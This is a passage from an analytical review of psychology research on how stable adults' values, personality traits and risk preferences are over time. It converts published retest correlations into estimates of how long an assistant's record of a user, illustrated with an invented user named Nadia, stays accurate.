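If the theory of values is right, Nadia's preference for independence over security should outlast everything else in her record. A ban on night flights might change her mind about the runway, but it shouldn't change how much she cares about running her own life. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect, because adults' scores on value questionnaires typically correlate at about .6 over three or four years, no higher than for personality traits. Part of the gap between .6 and a perfect correlation comes from using short questionnaires, and estimates of how long values last depend heavily on how large that part is.

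### The circle of values

Most of this research uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He arranged ten basic values in a circle, so that neighbours share a motivation and opposites conflict. The values fall into four groups. Self-transcendence, which includes universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for the people around you), lies opposite self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. Openness to change, which includes self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, lies opposite conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Nadia's independence is a form of self-direction, so her record ranks two values from opposite sides of the circle.

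In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Refusing serves self-direction but goes against conformity and security, while complying does the reverse. Someone who cares strongly about both sides will keep facing this conflict, so most people come to favour one side.

Theorists have several reasons to expect values to last. Values apply across many situations, so a change in one situation shouldn't overturn them. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values while growing up and mostly keep them afterwards. Lake and colleagues add that acting on a value may strengthen it, which would make it harder to change.

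When values do change, the circle partly predicts how. Bardi and colleagues ran four studies, including one of 811 high-school students over nine months. When one value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to become slightly more important and its opposites less so. This is partly due to the scoring. The researchers scored each value relative to the person's average rating, so a rise in one score had to be offset by a fall elsewhere. But the scoring doesn't explain why the falls were mostly on the opposite side of the circle. So if an assistant learns that Nadia now cares more about security, it has some reason to suspect that she cares less about independence.

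### Retests from six weeks to twelve years

The longest studies of adults come from Germany and the Netherlands. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* One followed 242 highly educated supporters of the peace movement from about age 28 to 46, surveying them every three and a half years. The other was a representative sample, from which they took 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978.

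People in the representative panel rated how important they found things like career success, travel and having children, rather than answering questions about Schwartz's values. Buchinger and colleagues analysed the same questions as life goals. Smallenbroek and colleagues regrouped them to fit Schwartz's circle of values, after checking in a separate survey of 1,027 people that they lined up reasonably well with a standard value questionnaire. "Conservation" in this panel therefore means wanting a happy partnership and children. Whether an answer counts as a goal or a value can depend partly on how researchers label it.

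*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people three times between the ages of 20 and 28. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) cites an average retest correlation of .75 over six weeks.

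| People | Interval | Average retest correlation | Range across values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 6 weeks | .75 | – |
| 2,875 Australian adults (Lake and colleagues) | 2 years | .55 | .42 to .75 |
| German public, from age 21 | 2 years | .45 | .35 to .55 |
| High-school students | 3 years | – | .30 to .56 |
| German peace activists, five intervals | 3.5 years | .61 | .48 to .69 |
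| German public, from age 42 | 4 years | .64 | .56 to .72 |
| Young adults, from age 20 | 4 years | .69 | – |
| The same young adults, from age 24 | 4 years | .77 | – |
| German public, from age 26 | 9 years | .45 | .32 to .50 |
| 1,599 Dutch adults (Leijen and colleagues) | 12 years | .44 | – |

The German averages are simple means across the four groups of values.

Among the German public, the correlation was about .45 both over two years from age 21 and over nine years from age 26. Over four years from age 42, it was .64. The questions were the same throughout, and the length of the interval explains little of the difference. People's values probably became steadier as they got older. The young adults' figures are high for their age, possibly because the researchers had corrected them for random error.

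Verbal descriptions of stability are less useful than these numbers, because researchers can describe the same results differently. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They called the participants' value priorities "highly stable", except for conservation values among women. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the stability in the same study as moderate.

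Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the Dutch panel, keeping people who had missed some of the surveys, which gave them 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years. They found that 45% to 59% of the variance in each value came from lasting differences between people, and they describe the rest as change within individuals, which overstates how much people changed. If answers six weeks apart correlate at only .75, about a quarter of the variance is random error or passing fluctuation, which would leave about another quarter, on average, for slower change. Steady trends in individuals explained only 1% to 2% of the variance, so most of that slower change wasn't a gradual drift in one direction.

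They also conclude that hedonism changes most within individuals, because lasting differences between people made up the smallest share of its variation. But they measured hedonism with a single item, "a comfortable life", and random error in a single item would also lower that share.

### Kindness above power

Profile stability matters when an assistant has to choose between Nadia's priorities, but it can be high just because most people rank certain values alike. In the invented example below, Nadia rates four values from 0 to 10, and the average person's ratings stay the same for three years.

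| | Kindness | Security | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Nadia at 31 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Nadia at 34 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Nadia at 31, minus the average | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Nadia at 34, minus the average | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

An assistant would have done much better by assuming Nadia was average than by using her old record. Her old ratings correlate at .70 with her ratings at 34, while the average person's ratings correlate with them at .97. All of the agreement between her old and new ratings comes from kindness and power, which she rates exactly as the average person does. Subtracting the average person's ratings leaves her distinctive profile, and her two distinctive profiles correlate at −1.0.

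Real people share many priorities too. In the activist panel, self-transcendence was by far the most important group of values and self-enhancement the least. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that Dutch men and women ranked their values similarly but differed in how important they considered each one. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* found that even children in the first years of school put self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last, as adults usually do.

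In the study of high-school students, profile stability averaged .66 over three years, while distinctive profile stability averaged .45. These two figures give a rough estimate of how much the students had in common. Suppose that shared priorities account for a share $m$ of the variation within each student's profile, that this share is the same for everyone, and that the shared priorities don't change. Then

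$$0.66 = m + (1 - m) \times 0.45$$

so $m$ is .38. This is also the average correlation between the profiles of two randomly chosen students. The group's average profile does better still, with a correlation of √.38 = .62 with a typical student's. A student's own three-year-old profile, at .66, was therefore only slightly more accurate than assuming that the student was typical.

The old profile is still worth keeping, because combining it with the group average gives a better prediction than using either alone. Under the same assumptions, the best prediction starts from the group average and adds 45% of the student's difference from the average three years earlier. This prediction correlates .71 with the student's current profile. An assistant with an old record of someone's values could similarly move any unusual priorities a little more than halfway back towards the average.

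The young adults' profile correlations are also less impressive because people share priorities. For a quarter of them, the correlation between their profiles at ages 24 and 28 was .61 or lower. If they were as similar to each other as the high-school students were, the group's average profile would have matched a typical person's profile about that closely.

### Do values outlast everything else?

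The best support for the claim that values are unusually durable is Jin's 2010 thesis, *Stability and change in values*, a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies. Jin found that values were more stable than personality traits and about as stable as interests in types of work. But the thesis predates the publications behind the table's adult figures over intervals of two years or more, and it divided values into intrinsic, extrinsic, social and status values instead of using Schwartz's circle. It may therefore have covered rather different questions.

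The newer figures, however, suggest that values are less stable than personality traits. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000), a meta-analysis of 152 longitudinal studies, estimated a retest correlation of .64 over 6.7 years for traits measured at age 30. The activists' values had a slightly lower correlation, .61, over about half that time. Lake and colleagues, who measured both values and traits in largely the same people, found average two-year correlations of .55 for values and .75 for traits.

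Comparing observed correlations can make values look less stable relative to traits than they are if the value questionnaires are less reliable, which is likely when they are short. The activists' scores for each group of values were based on only two or three questions. If trait questionnaires have a reliability of .80, the latent correlation for traits is .64 / .80 = .80 over 6.7 years. The table shows the corresponding latent correlation for the activists' values, assuming it falls at a constant rate.

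| Assumed reliability of the value scores | Latent correlation after 3.5 years | Projected to 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| .65 | .94 | .88 |
| .75 | .81 | .67 |
| .90 | .68 | .47 |

In this projection, values are more stable than traits only if the reliability of the value scores is below about .68. The projection may somewhat understate the stability of values because it assumes that their latent correlation falls at a constant rate, when it may level off.

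Correcting for measurement error with internal consistency, the usual estimate of reliability, would make values look more stable than they are. In Bardi and colleagues' study of high-school students, internal consistency was only .47 for tradition, but every value had a retest correlation of at least .58 over nine months. Dividing .58 by .47 gives a latent correlation of 1.23, which is impossible. The questions about tradition probably cover different aspects of it, so answers to them agree poorly with one another even though people answer each one fairly consistently over time.

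In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, people who knew the participants rated the participants' values and personality traits twice, three years apart. Their ratings of values were no less stable than their ratings of traits, or than the participants' ratings of their own values. This suggests that values don't appear stable only because people repeat a familiar description of themselves. It is also mildly encouraging for an assistant that infers values from what a user does, although acquaintances may also stick to their first impressions.

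Values don't clearly outlast attitudes either. With a reliability of .75, the activists' values have a latent correlation of .81 after three and a half years, compared with a rough estimate of .80 to .90 after four years for a typical attitude question in the General Social Survey. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) likewise found that values and social attitudes were both fairly stable and changed gradually. Values seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse, so values may be more fundamental without lasting longer.

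Values are generally more stable when a person considers them important. For power over resources, Lake and colleagues estimated a two-year correlation of .92 around the 80th percentile of importance and .25 around the 20th. Across all twenty values in their questionnaire, the average at the 80th percentile was .77, compared with .55 overall. Benevolence was an exception because its stability didn't rise with importance. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push nearly everyone to act kindly, however much they value kindness. An assistant should therefore trust "wealth matters a great deal to her" for longer than "wealth matters little to her", but it has less reason to make that distinction for kindness.

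### From correlations to horizons

Two of the adult averages can be converted into rough staleness horizons: the activists' .61 over three and a half years and the Dutch .44 over twelve. The conversion again assumes that the latent correlation starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate. It also needs a reliability estimate, and published retest figures differ. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite .75 over six weeks, while Bardi and colleagues cite about .90 over a month. Values are unlikely to change enough in the extra two weeks to explain the gap, so the table uses both figures.

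| Observed correlation | Assumed reliability | Latent correlation falls below .8 | Latent correlation falls below .7 | Half-life of latent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .61 over 3.5 years | .75 | 3.8 years | 6.0 years | 12 years |
| .61 over 3.5 years | .90 | 2.0 years | 3.2 years | 6 years |
| .44 over 12 years | .75 | 5.0 years | 8.0 years | 16 years |
| .44 over 12 years | .90 | 3.7 years | 6.0 years | 12 years |

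Switching from one reliability figure to the other changes the horizons by at least a third. The lower reliability figure is probably more accurate for questionnaires this short, but neither comes from the questionnaires used in these two panels.

The Dutch figure gives longer horizons, as expected if change slows down or some differences between people never fade. The activists' figure is the better guide for a record that is three or four years old, because it covers about that interval. Peace activists aren't typical Germans, but the representative panel had a similar correlation over four years from age 42.

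These horizons apply to people's true values. Scores with a reliability of .75 correlate with true values at only √.75 = .87, even when they are new. At the activists' rate of change, the correlation between the record and the person's current values falls below .8 after 1.3 years and below .7 after 3.6 years. Nadia's three-year-old record would still meet the .7 standard, but it would have fallen below .8 more than a year and a half ago.

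The correlations leave out change that everyone shares, which is small over a few years but adds up over decades. In the representative German panel, the average importance of openness to change fell by 0.43 points on a four-point scale over 26 years, or about 0.7 standard deviations. At a constant rate, that would be less than 0.1 standard deviations in three years. But an assistant can't safely apply the same adjustment to everyone. Openness to change became less important to the activists in their thirties but had recovered by their mid-forties. Conservation values became more important in both German panels, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that these values became less important to New Zealanders over three years.

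Nadia's record also compares two values, and that comparison can go out of date faster than either rating. If security gains importance for her at the same rate as independence loses it, the gap between them closes twice as fast as either rating changes. In the invented ratings, independence began three points ahead, so a shift of just over one and a half points in each would have reversed their order. If it had begun only one point ahead, just over half a point in each would have been enough. An assistant should therefore store how strongly she prefers one value to the other, as well as which one she puts first.

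## How long do personality traits and risk preferences last?

The interviewer also recorded that Nadia is outgoing. Psychologists have retested traits like this since at least the 1930s, when a researcher called Kelly began a study of engaged couples. In the twenty-year results that Replication Index discusses, sociability scores correlated at .78 over one year and .45 over twenty. If the decay rate is constant, these figures imply a reliability of .80 and a latent correlation that halves every 24 years. The latent correlation would be about .92 after three years, so "outgoing" should still describe Nadia fairly well, though it is only indirect evidence of how she wants to spend a Friday evening.

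Most researchers now sort traits into the Big Five: extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness, conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), neuroticism, and openness to new experiences.

### Sixty years of retests, pooled

Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 3,217 retest correlations and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. The average rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30, and about .74 between ages 50 and 70. The horizons in the table are calculated from these averages, assuming a reliability of .80 and a constant rate of decay.

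| Age | Observed correlation over 6.7 years | Latent correlation | Latent correlation falls below .8 | Half-life of latent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | .31 | .39 | 1.6 years | 5 years |
| College years | .54 | .68 | 3.8 years | 12 years |
| 30 | .64 | .80 | 6.7 years | 21 years |
| 50 to 70 | .74 | .93 | 19 years | 60 years |

The .8 horizon depends heavily on the assumed reliability. For someone aged 30, it is 4.4 years at a reliability of .90 and 17 years at .70. A reliability of .70 can't be right for the oldest group, because .74 / .70 is more than 1.

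The same meta-analysis estimated the average correlation at .55 after one year, .52 after five, .49 after ten, .41 after twenty and .25 after forty. The one-year figure is lower than the 6.7-year figure for people aged 30 because these averages include children, whose traits are much less stable. Replication Index corrects the averages for random error and gets .98, .90, .82, .67 and .45, which is what a latent correlation of .98 a year would produce. The correction isn't entirely consistent, because it lists a reliability of about .73, while an observed correlation of .55 and a latent one of .98 imply .56. Either the pooled measures were quite unreliable, or some real change happens within the first year and then levels off.

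*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues, covers newer studies of 178,503 people in 189 samples. It again found that rank-order stability rises in early life, but it found little evidence of a further rise after age 25. If so, the long horizon in the table's last row is probably due in part to the small samples and mixed questionnaires of the older studies, and Nadia's record at 31 should last about as long as a 55-year-old's. Stability may even fall later in life. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022), by Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, found a clear decline after age 50 in an Australian panel but more mixed results in a German one.

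Bleidorn and colleagues also found that narrow aspects of a trait were less stable than the broad trait, much as music genres were less stable than styles.

### How much of a trait never fades?

All the half-lives above assume that differences in a trait eventually fade completely. If Anusic and Schimmack's MASC estimate is right, 83% of the reliable differences in personality traits never fade, so the latent correlation can't fall below .83. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, 42% to 56% of the reliable differences can fade, compared with 17% for traits under that estimate.

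The part that fades seems to fade quickly. In a later blog post, Schimmack recalls a yearly carry-over of about .3, which implies a half-life of about seven months. But the stable share in that post is about 70% instead of 83%. If an assistant requires a latent correlation of .8, the record never becomes stale with a stable share of 83%, but becomes stale after 11 months with a share of 70%.

The same post analyses a German panel that measured the Big Five four times between 2005 and 2017. Stable shares ranged from .64 for conscientiousness to .74 for extraversion, close to the lower MASC figure. Changes lasted much longer than the MASC estimates implied, with yearly carry-overs between .65 and .79. The table uses the averages across the five traits.

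| Estimate | Stable share | Yearly carry-over of the changing part | Half-life of the changing part | Latent correlation after 3 years | After 20 years | Falls below .8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASC, published share | .83 | .30 | 7 months | .83 | .83 | Never |
| MASC, as recalled later | .70 | .30 | 7 months | .71 | .70 | 11 months |
| German panel | .69 | .74 | 2.3 years | .82 | .69 | 3.4 years |
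| No stable share | 0 | .98 | 34 years | .94 | .67 | 11 years |

The estimates in the three lower rows are nearly the same at twenty years but differ considerably at three years, the more useful interval for an assistant. The German estimates are probably the best guide of the four because they come from one large group that answered the same questions four times. But they use only three questions per trait, and Usami's simulations showed that four waves are barely enough to separate a stable share from slow change.

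A US panel suggests that the German curve may be too low over longer periods. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) reports twenty-year correlations for five traits, from .72 for neuroticism to .85 for extraversion, after a statistical model removed some of the measurement error. All five are above the German curve's .69. The post then applies Heise's formula to get .83 to .92, but as in the invented food panel, the formula overstates stability if there is a stable share. If the German curve were exactly right, the formula would turn a true twenty-year correlation of .69 into .96.

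Records made in youth predict later traits much less well. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the traits of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and fifty years later. The average correlation was .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error, so the stable share at sixteen must be far below 83%. Fraley and Roberts had predicted that uncorrected correlations starting in adolescence would level off at about .20, close to the .23 observed.

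Damian and colleagues also describe a study that found almost no correlation between personality ratings made 63 years apart. Teachers rated the 174 participants at age 14, and the participants rated themselves at 77, so the result may reflect the change of rater as much as the passage of time. An assistant could likewise mistake a change of rater for a change in Nadia if it compared her description of herself with its own impression of her three years later.

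Some personality traits are more stable than others. Among the Berkeley students whose life goals researchers followed, the latent correlation from the end of college to about age 41 was .81 for openness, .66 for extraversion and .46 for neuroticism. In the US panel, extraversion was the most stable of the five traits and neuroticism the least. A record of someone's extraversion is therefore relatively likely to stay accurate.

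### When everyone changes together

The average levels of people's traits change substantially over a lifetime, but correlations don't measure this shared change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels from the US, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people. They estimated the average level of each trait, and of many other characteristics, at every age from 15 to 90. The table gives some of their results in standard deviations.

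| Characteristic | Difference between ages 15 and 90 | Sum of all yearly changes, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.51 | 1.38 |
| Self-esteem | +0.22 | 1.43 |
| Church attendance | 0.00 | 1.21 |

By either measure, traits change about as much as life satisfaction and self-esteem. Most people expect traits to be more stable. When Wright and colleagues asked 887 US adults how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, respondents rated the Big Five as changing less than health, finances, social life or people's views of themselves.

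The study supports the title's claim only in relative terms. Its rating scale ran from 0 to 11 and had no units, so it can show that people rank traits too low compared with other characteristics, but not that they underestimate the size of the change. Random variation in the yearly estimates also inflates the figures in the last column. Church attendance was the same at 90 as at 15 but still accumulated 1.21 standard deviations of change. Some of that was probably a real rise and fall, but 75 random yearly variations of .016 would be enough to produce it.

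Rank-order stability can be high even when a group's average changes. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, agreeableness correlated at .50 over six years while its average rose by 0.72 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a student who was average among classmates at both the start and the end would have finished more agreeable than about 76% of the class had been six years earlier. A record from the start would still show that student's rank in the class correctly but would understate the student's agreeableness.

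An assistant therefore needs to distinguish records that compare a person with her peers from records that describe only her. If everyone starts going out less, "more outgoing than most people her age" can stay true even though "enjoys two parties a week" no longer is.

Over a few years, though, the shared shift is tiny compared with the changes that individuals make in different directions. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions and have a latent correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of individual changes is

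$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The table's extraversion rows combine the average yearly change from Wright and colleagues with the German panel's estimates for that trait. The last row uses the fifty-year study, in which the average trait shifted by half a standard deviation. The last column again assumes a bell curve.

| What changed | Average shift | Latent correlation | Spread of individual changes | People who moved against the average |
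|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion over 3 years | −0.03 | .86 | 0.53 | 48% |
| Extraversion over 20 years | −0.21 | .74 | 0.72 | 39% |
| An average trait over 50 years | 0.50 | .31 | 1.17 | 34% |

After three years, almost as many people have become more outgoing as have become less outgoing. Lowering everyone's extraversion score by the average decline would therefore reduce an assistant's typical error by less than 1%. Even after fifty years, the equivalent adjustment would reduce it by only about 8%. An assistant that serves one person should mostly ignore average trends and look for signs that this person has changed.

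The trends also vary between groups. Conscientiousness rose in the eight panels combined, but fell by 0.25 standard deviations among the medical students. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults in the US for up to 12 years. People mostly kept their rank, with correlations of .66 to .80, but average scores on all five traits fell slightly, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. In the German panel, Schimmack found small drops after the first survey and no steady trend. Schimmack suspected that taking part in the survey, or something about the period, had affected the answers.

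Damian and colleagues also found that over fifty years, between 20% and 60% of people, depending on the trait, had changed by more than random error would easily explain. Shorter studies also find such changes. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*, a ten-year cohort study, reports correlations of .61 to .74 but also considerable changes in some participants.

After fifty years, a person's own record can be a worse guide to their personality than the average person's profile. In the fifty-year study, people's trait profiles at about age 66 correlated at .37 with their own profiles from adolescence and at .62 with the average profile. As with values, the correlation with their own earlier profiles was lower, at .17, when the researchers looked only at what was distinctive about each person.

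### Willingness to take risks

If Nadia's assistant has to choose between shares and a savings account for the flat fund, it needs to know how much risk she wants to take. Her answer would be a preference the assistant can act on directly, although researchers often study willingness to take risks the way they study traits.

The meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, which supplied the formula for MASC, covered 358 measures of risk preference from 33 panels, with 579,114 people. In some measures, people describe themselves, for example by rating how willing they are to take risks in general. In others, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking alcohol. In behavioural tasks, they choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

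| Kind of measure | Reliability | 95% interval | Least and most reliable areas | Correlation with the person's true level that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | .61 | .52 to .70 | Work (.52), recreation (.66) | .78 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | .60 | .42 to .78 | Ethics (.18), smoking (.91) | .77 |
| Behavioural tasks | .25 | .17 to .34 | Insurance (.21), investment (.33) | .50 |

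The last column is the square root of the reliability. A record based on one of these tasks describes the person poorly even when it is new.

The low retest correlations of risk tasks don't show that people's appetite for risk changes quickly. A typical task would correlate with itself at only .25 even if no one had changed, and Bagaïni and colleagues found comparable patterns of real change for all three kinds of measure.

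Suppose true willingness to take risks correlates at .80 over five years. Self-descriptions would then correlate at .61 × .80 = .49 and tasks at .25 × .80 = .20. Assuming simple exponential decay, the half-life would be 4.8 years for self-descriptions and 2.2 years for tasks, even though the underlying change is the same.

We know less about how results on the tasks change over time, because the tasks supplied only about 2% of the retest correlations, mostly over shorter intervals. The "error" may also include real but very brief shifts, such as feeling bold after a good morning. These would be no more useful than accidental answers to an assistant planning years ahead.

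Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons why tasks are so noisy. A task's rules may constrain people so tightly that their usual tendencies hardly show, and the results can depend on how well someone handles numbers. A person answering a general question can instead draw on memories of many past occasions, so the answer is already partly an average.

If the errors are independent, averaging about five sessions of a task would match the reliability of one typical self-description. But the different kinds of measure barely agree, and more sessions wouldn't fix that. If self-descriptions and tasks measured the same thing, their reliabilities would allow a correlation of √(.61 × .25) = .39, but the actual average was about .1 or less. Correcting for error raises that to only about .26, so most of the disagreement remains. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability explained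 less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether two measures were of the same kind and about the same area of life.

How often people take risks is a doubtful substitute for either. Smoking has a reliability of .91, but partly because it is addictive, and people may keep smoking when they would like to stop. Frequency also depends on opportunity. With a baby and a job forty kilometres away, Nadia may drive far more and drink far less than she did at thirty-one. An assistant that counted those behaviours could mistake a change in her circumstances for a change in her attitude to risk.

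Self-descriptions agree with one another better, with an average correlation of .41, or about .67 after correction for measurement error. Someone can still be bold on a mountain and cautious with money, so the assistant should ask Nadia how much risk she would accept with her savings for the flat. As with attitudes, averaging three such answers would raise the reliability from .61 to .82 if their errors are independent.

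Self-descriptions of risk preference should stay accurate nearly as long as trait scores. Bagaïni and colleagues found that their stability was comparable to that of the Big Five, though somewhat lower. If risk preference followed the German curve for traits, the latent correlation after three years would be .82. A single self-description from three years ago would then correlate at .64 with Nadia's current willingness to take risks. The average of three self-descriptions from that time would correlate at .74, and a single task result at only .41.

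## What horizon does each domain get when the figures are combined?

In adults, the estimated horizons for life goals, settled attitudes, values and traits are mostly about three and a half to seven years. The evidence is too weak to rank these domains with confidence. A record of a specific plan, such as Nadia's plan for the flat, can become outdated much sooner.

James Conley's 1984 summary of long-running studies amounts to a ranking of this kind. According to Replication Index, his yearly estimates were .99 for intelligence tests, .98 for personality and .93 for self-opinion. At constant rates of decay, the latent correlation would fall below .8 after 22 years for intelligence, 11 for personality and 3 for self-opinion. His estimate for intelligence may be too low, since it implies a correlation of .55 after 59 years, and a study that tested people at ages 11 and 70 found .67. Moderate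 errors wouldn't change the order of Conley's three domains because they are so far apart, but the domains in Nadia's record are much closer together.

### The combined table

Suppose a study finds a latent correlation of $L$ after $T$ years. If a share $S$ of the true differences between people never fades and the rest fades at a constant rate, the latent correlation falls below .8 after

$$t = T \times \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.8 - S}{1 - S}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{L - S}{1 - S}\right)}$$

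The table applies this formula with a low stable share of 0, which means everything eventually fades, and a high one of .5. Atherton and colleagues found a latent correlation of .49 for life goals after 22 years, so a share much above .5 wouldn't fit their data. A dagger marks an estimate that the author calculated from published results. The half-lives and horizons in the text are also estimates of this kind.

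| Domain | Input | Naive half-life | Half-life after correction for error | Horizon at .8, low stable share | Horizon at .8, high stable share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary wants | | | | | | None |
| Lasting tastes: music genres | .41 to .67 over 21 months | 1.4 to 3 years† | | | | Low: young people only |
| Lasting tastes: music styles | .77 to .86 over 21 months | 4.6 to 8 years† | | | | Low: young people only |
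| Instrumental goals: New Year's resolutions | 55% kept after 1 month, 43% after 3 | 1 to 3 months† (survival time) | | | | Low: people may still want what they failed to do |
| Life goals, from age 18 | Latent .63 over 4 years | | 6 years† | 1.9 years† | 1.5 years† | Medium |
| Life goals, from age 23 | Latent .55 over 18 years | | 21 years† | 6.8 years† | 4.0 years† | Medium |
| Attitudes on passing issues | | | | | | None |
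| Settled attitudes | Latent .85† over 4 years | | 17 years† | 5.5 years† | 5.7 years† | Low: indirect estimate |
| Values, German activists | .61 over 3.5 years, reliability .75 | 4.9 years† | 12 years† | 3.8 years† | 3.8 years† | Medium |
| Values, Dutch adults | .44 over 12 years, reliability .75 | 10 years† | 16 years† | 5.0 years† | 3.5 years† | Medium |
| Traits, pooled studies, from age 30 | .64 over 6.7 years, reliability .80 | 10 years† | 21 years† | 6.7 years† | 6.7 years† | Medium |
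| Traits, German panel | Latent .78† over 4 years | | 11 years† | 3.6 years† | 3.5 years† | Medium |
| Self-described risk preference | Reliability .61, latent correlation borrowed from the German trait panel | 3.7 years† | 11 years† | 3.6 years† | 3.5 years† | Low: borrowed |

The row for Dutch adults' values shows the arithmetic. The observed correlation of .44 gives a naive half-life of 12 × ln .5 / ln .44 = 10 years. Dividing .44 by the reliability of .75 gives a latent correlation of .587, and so a half-life of 12 × ln .5 / ln .587 = 16 years. With no stable share, the horizon is 12 × ln .8 / ln .587 = 5.0 years. With a stable share of .5, the two fractions in the formula are .3 / .5 = .6 and .087 / .5 = .174, so the horizon is 12 × ln .6 / ln .174 = 3.5 years.

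A larger stable share gives a shorter horizon here because both curves have to pass through .587 at twelve years, and the one with the larger share must fall faster at first before it levels off. When the horizon is longer than the study, as for settled attitudes, a larger stable share lengthens it slightly. For the pooled trait studies, the size of the share makes no difference, because the latent correlation happens to be .80 at 6.7 years.

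The two values rows give closer horizons with a stable share of .5 (3.8 and 3.5 years) than with a stable share of zero (3.8 and 5.0 years). This suggests that about half of the true differences in values may last, although the two panels used different questionnaires in different countries.

The stable share for traits may be larger, but using the German panel's own average of .69, reported in Schimmack's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), barely changes the horizon. The 83% share that Anusic and Schimmack estimated would remove the horizon, but it is hard to reconcile with a latent correlation of .78 after four years.

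Several cells are empty because filling them would mean guessing. For music styles, the midpoint of the published correlations is .815. With no stable share, the horizon would be 21 years if the ratings had a reliability of .83, and 4 years if it were .90. The published figures give no reason to prefer either reliability. The data released with *HorizonBench* could at least fill a row for everyday tastes over three months. For passing issues, the horizon depends mainly on when the issue changes.

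Real records contain error from the start, so they fall below .8 sooner. With a reliability of .80, a trait record lasts half the 6.7 years in the table, and a single self-description of risk preference is already below .8 on the day Nadia gives it.

### Does the ranking hold?

Four broad domains have enough data to compare. The top row of the next table uses the longest interval available for each domain and assumes no stable share. Each of the other rows changes one assumption. All horizons are the author's own estimates, in years.

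| Assumption | Life goals | Settled attitudes | Values | Traits | Order, longest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest intervals, no stable share | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Goals, traits, attitudes, values |
| Half of the differences never fade | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 | Traits, attitudes, goals, values |
| Intervals of 3.5 to 4 years only | 1.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | Attitudes, values, traits, goals |
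| Reliability of .90 for values and traits | 6.8 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 | Goals, attitudes, traits, values |
| Reliability of .70 for values and traits | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 16.7 | Traits, goals, values, attitudes |

Every domain's rank changes with the assumption used. Life goals and attitudes each rank first under one assumption and last under another, while traits never rank last and values never rank first. Attitudes are even less certain than the table suggests, because their latent correlation over four years could be anywhere from .80 to .90. In the top row, a correlation of .80 would put them last, at 4.0 years, and .90 would put them first, at 8.5 years.

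The horizon for life goals is the one that depends most on the study's length. For the two-year study that Atherton and colleagues cite, the midpoint of the observed correlations gives a horizon of 1.1 years, assuming a reliability of .77, about the average for the Berkeley scales. Studies lasting 2, 4 and 18 years therefore give horizons of 1.1, 1.9 and 6.8 years. The shorter studies followed younger people, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could come from a latent correlation that falls quickly and then levels off, or from the two-year study's different questionnaire.

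The gap between specific plans and everything else is much larger. The median New Year's resolution lasted less than three months, while the shortest horizon for a broad domain is about a year. Part of that gap may come from how broad the researchers' questions were, because a resolution is one narrow plan and a life-goal score averages several broad aims.

### One question or many

This problem affects the whole table. Researchers often measure tastes and attitudes with one specific question and traits with many general ones. A trait score can therefore look more durable than an attitude even if both change at the same speed, just as a score for twelve savoury foods looks steadier than a rating of a single food.

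*Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect within a single questionnaire. In the study, 416 people answered the same 100 personality questions twice, about 13 days apart. The questionnaire measures six broad traits with 16 questions each, divided equally among four narrower aspects of the trait, called facets.

| What researchers scored | Questions per score | Median correlation over 13 days | Naive half-life |
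|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 16 | .88 | 10 weeks† |
| Facet | 4 | .81 | 6 weeks† |
| Single question | 1 | .65 | 3 weeks† |

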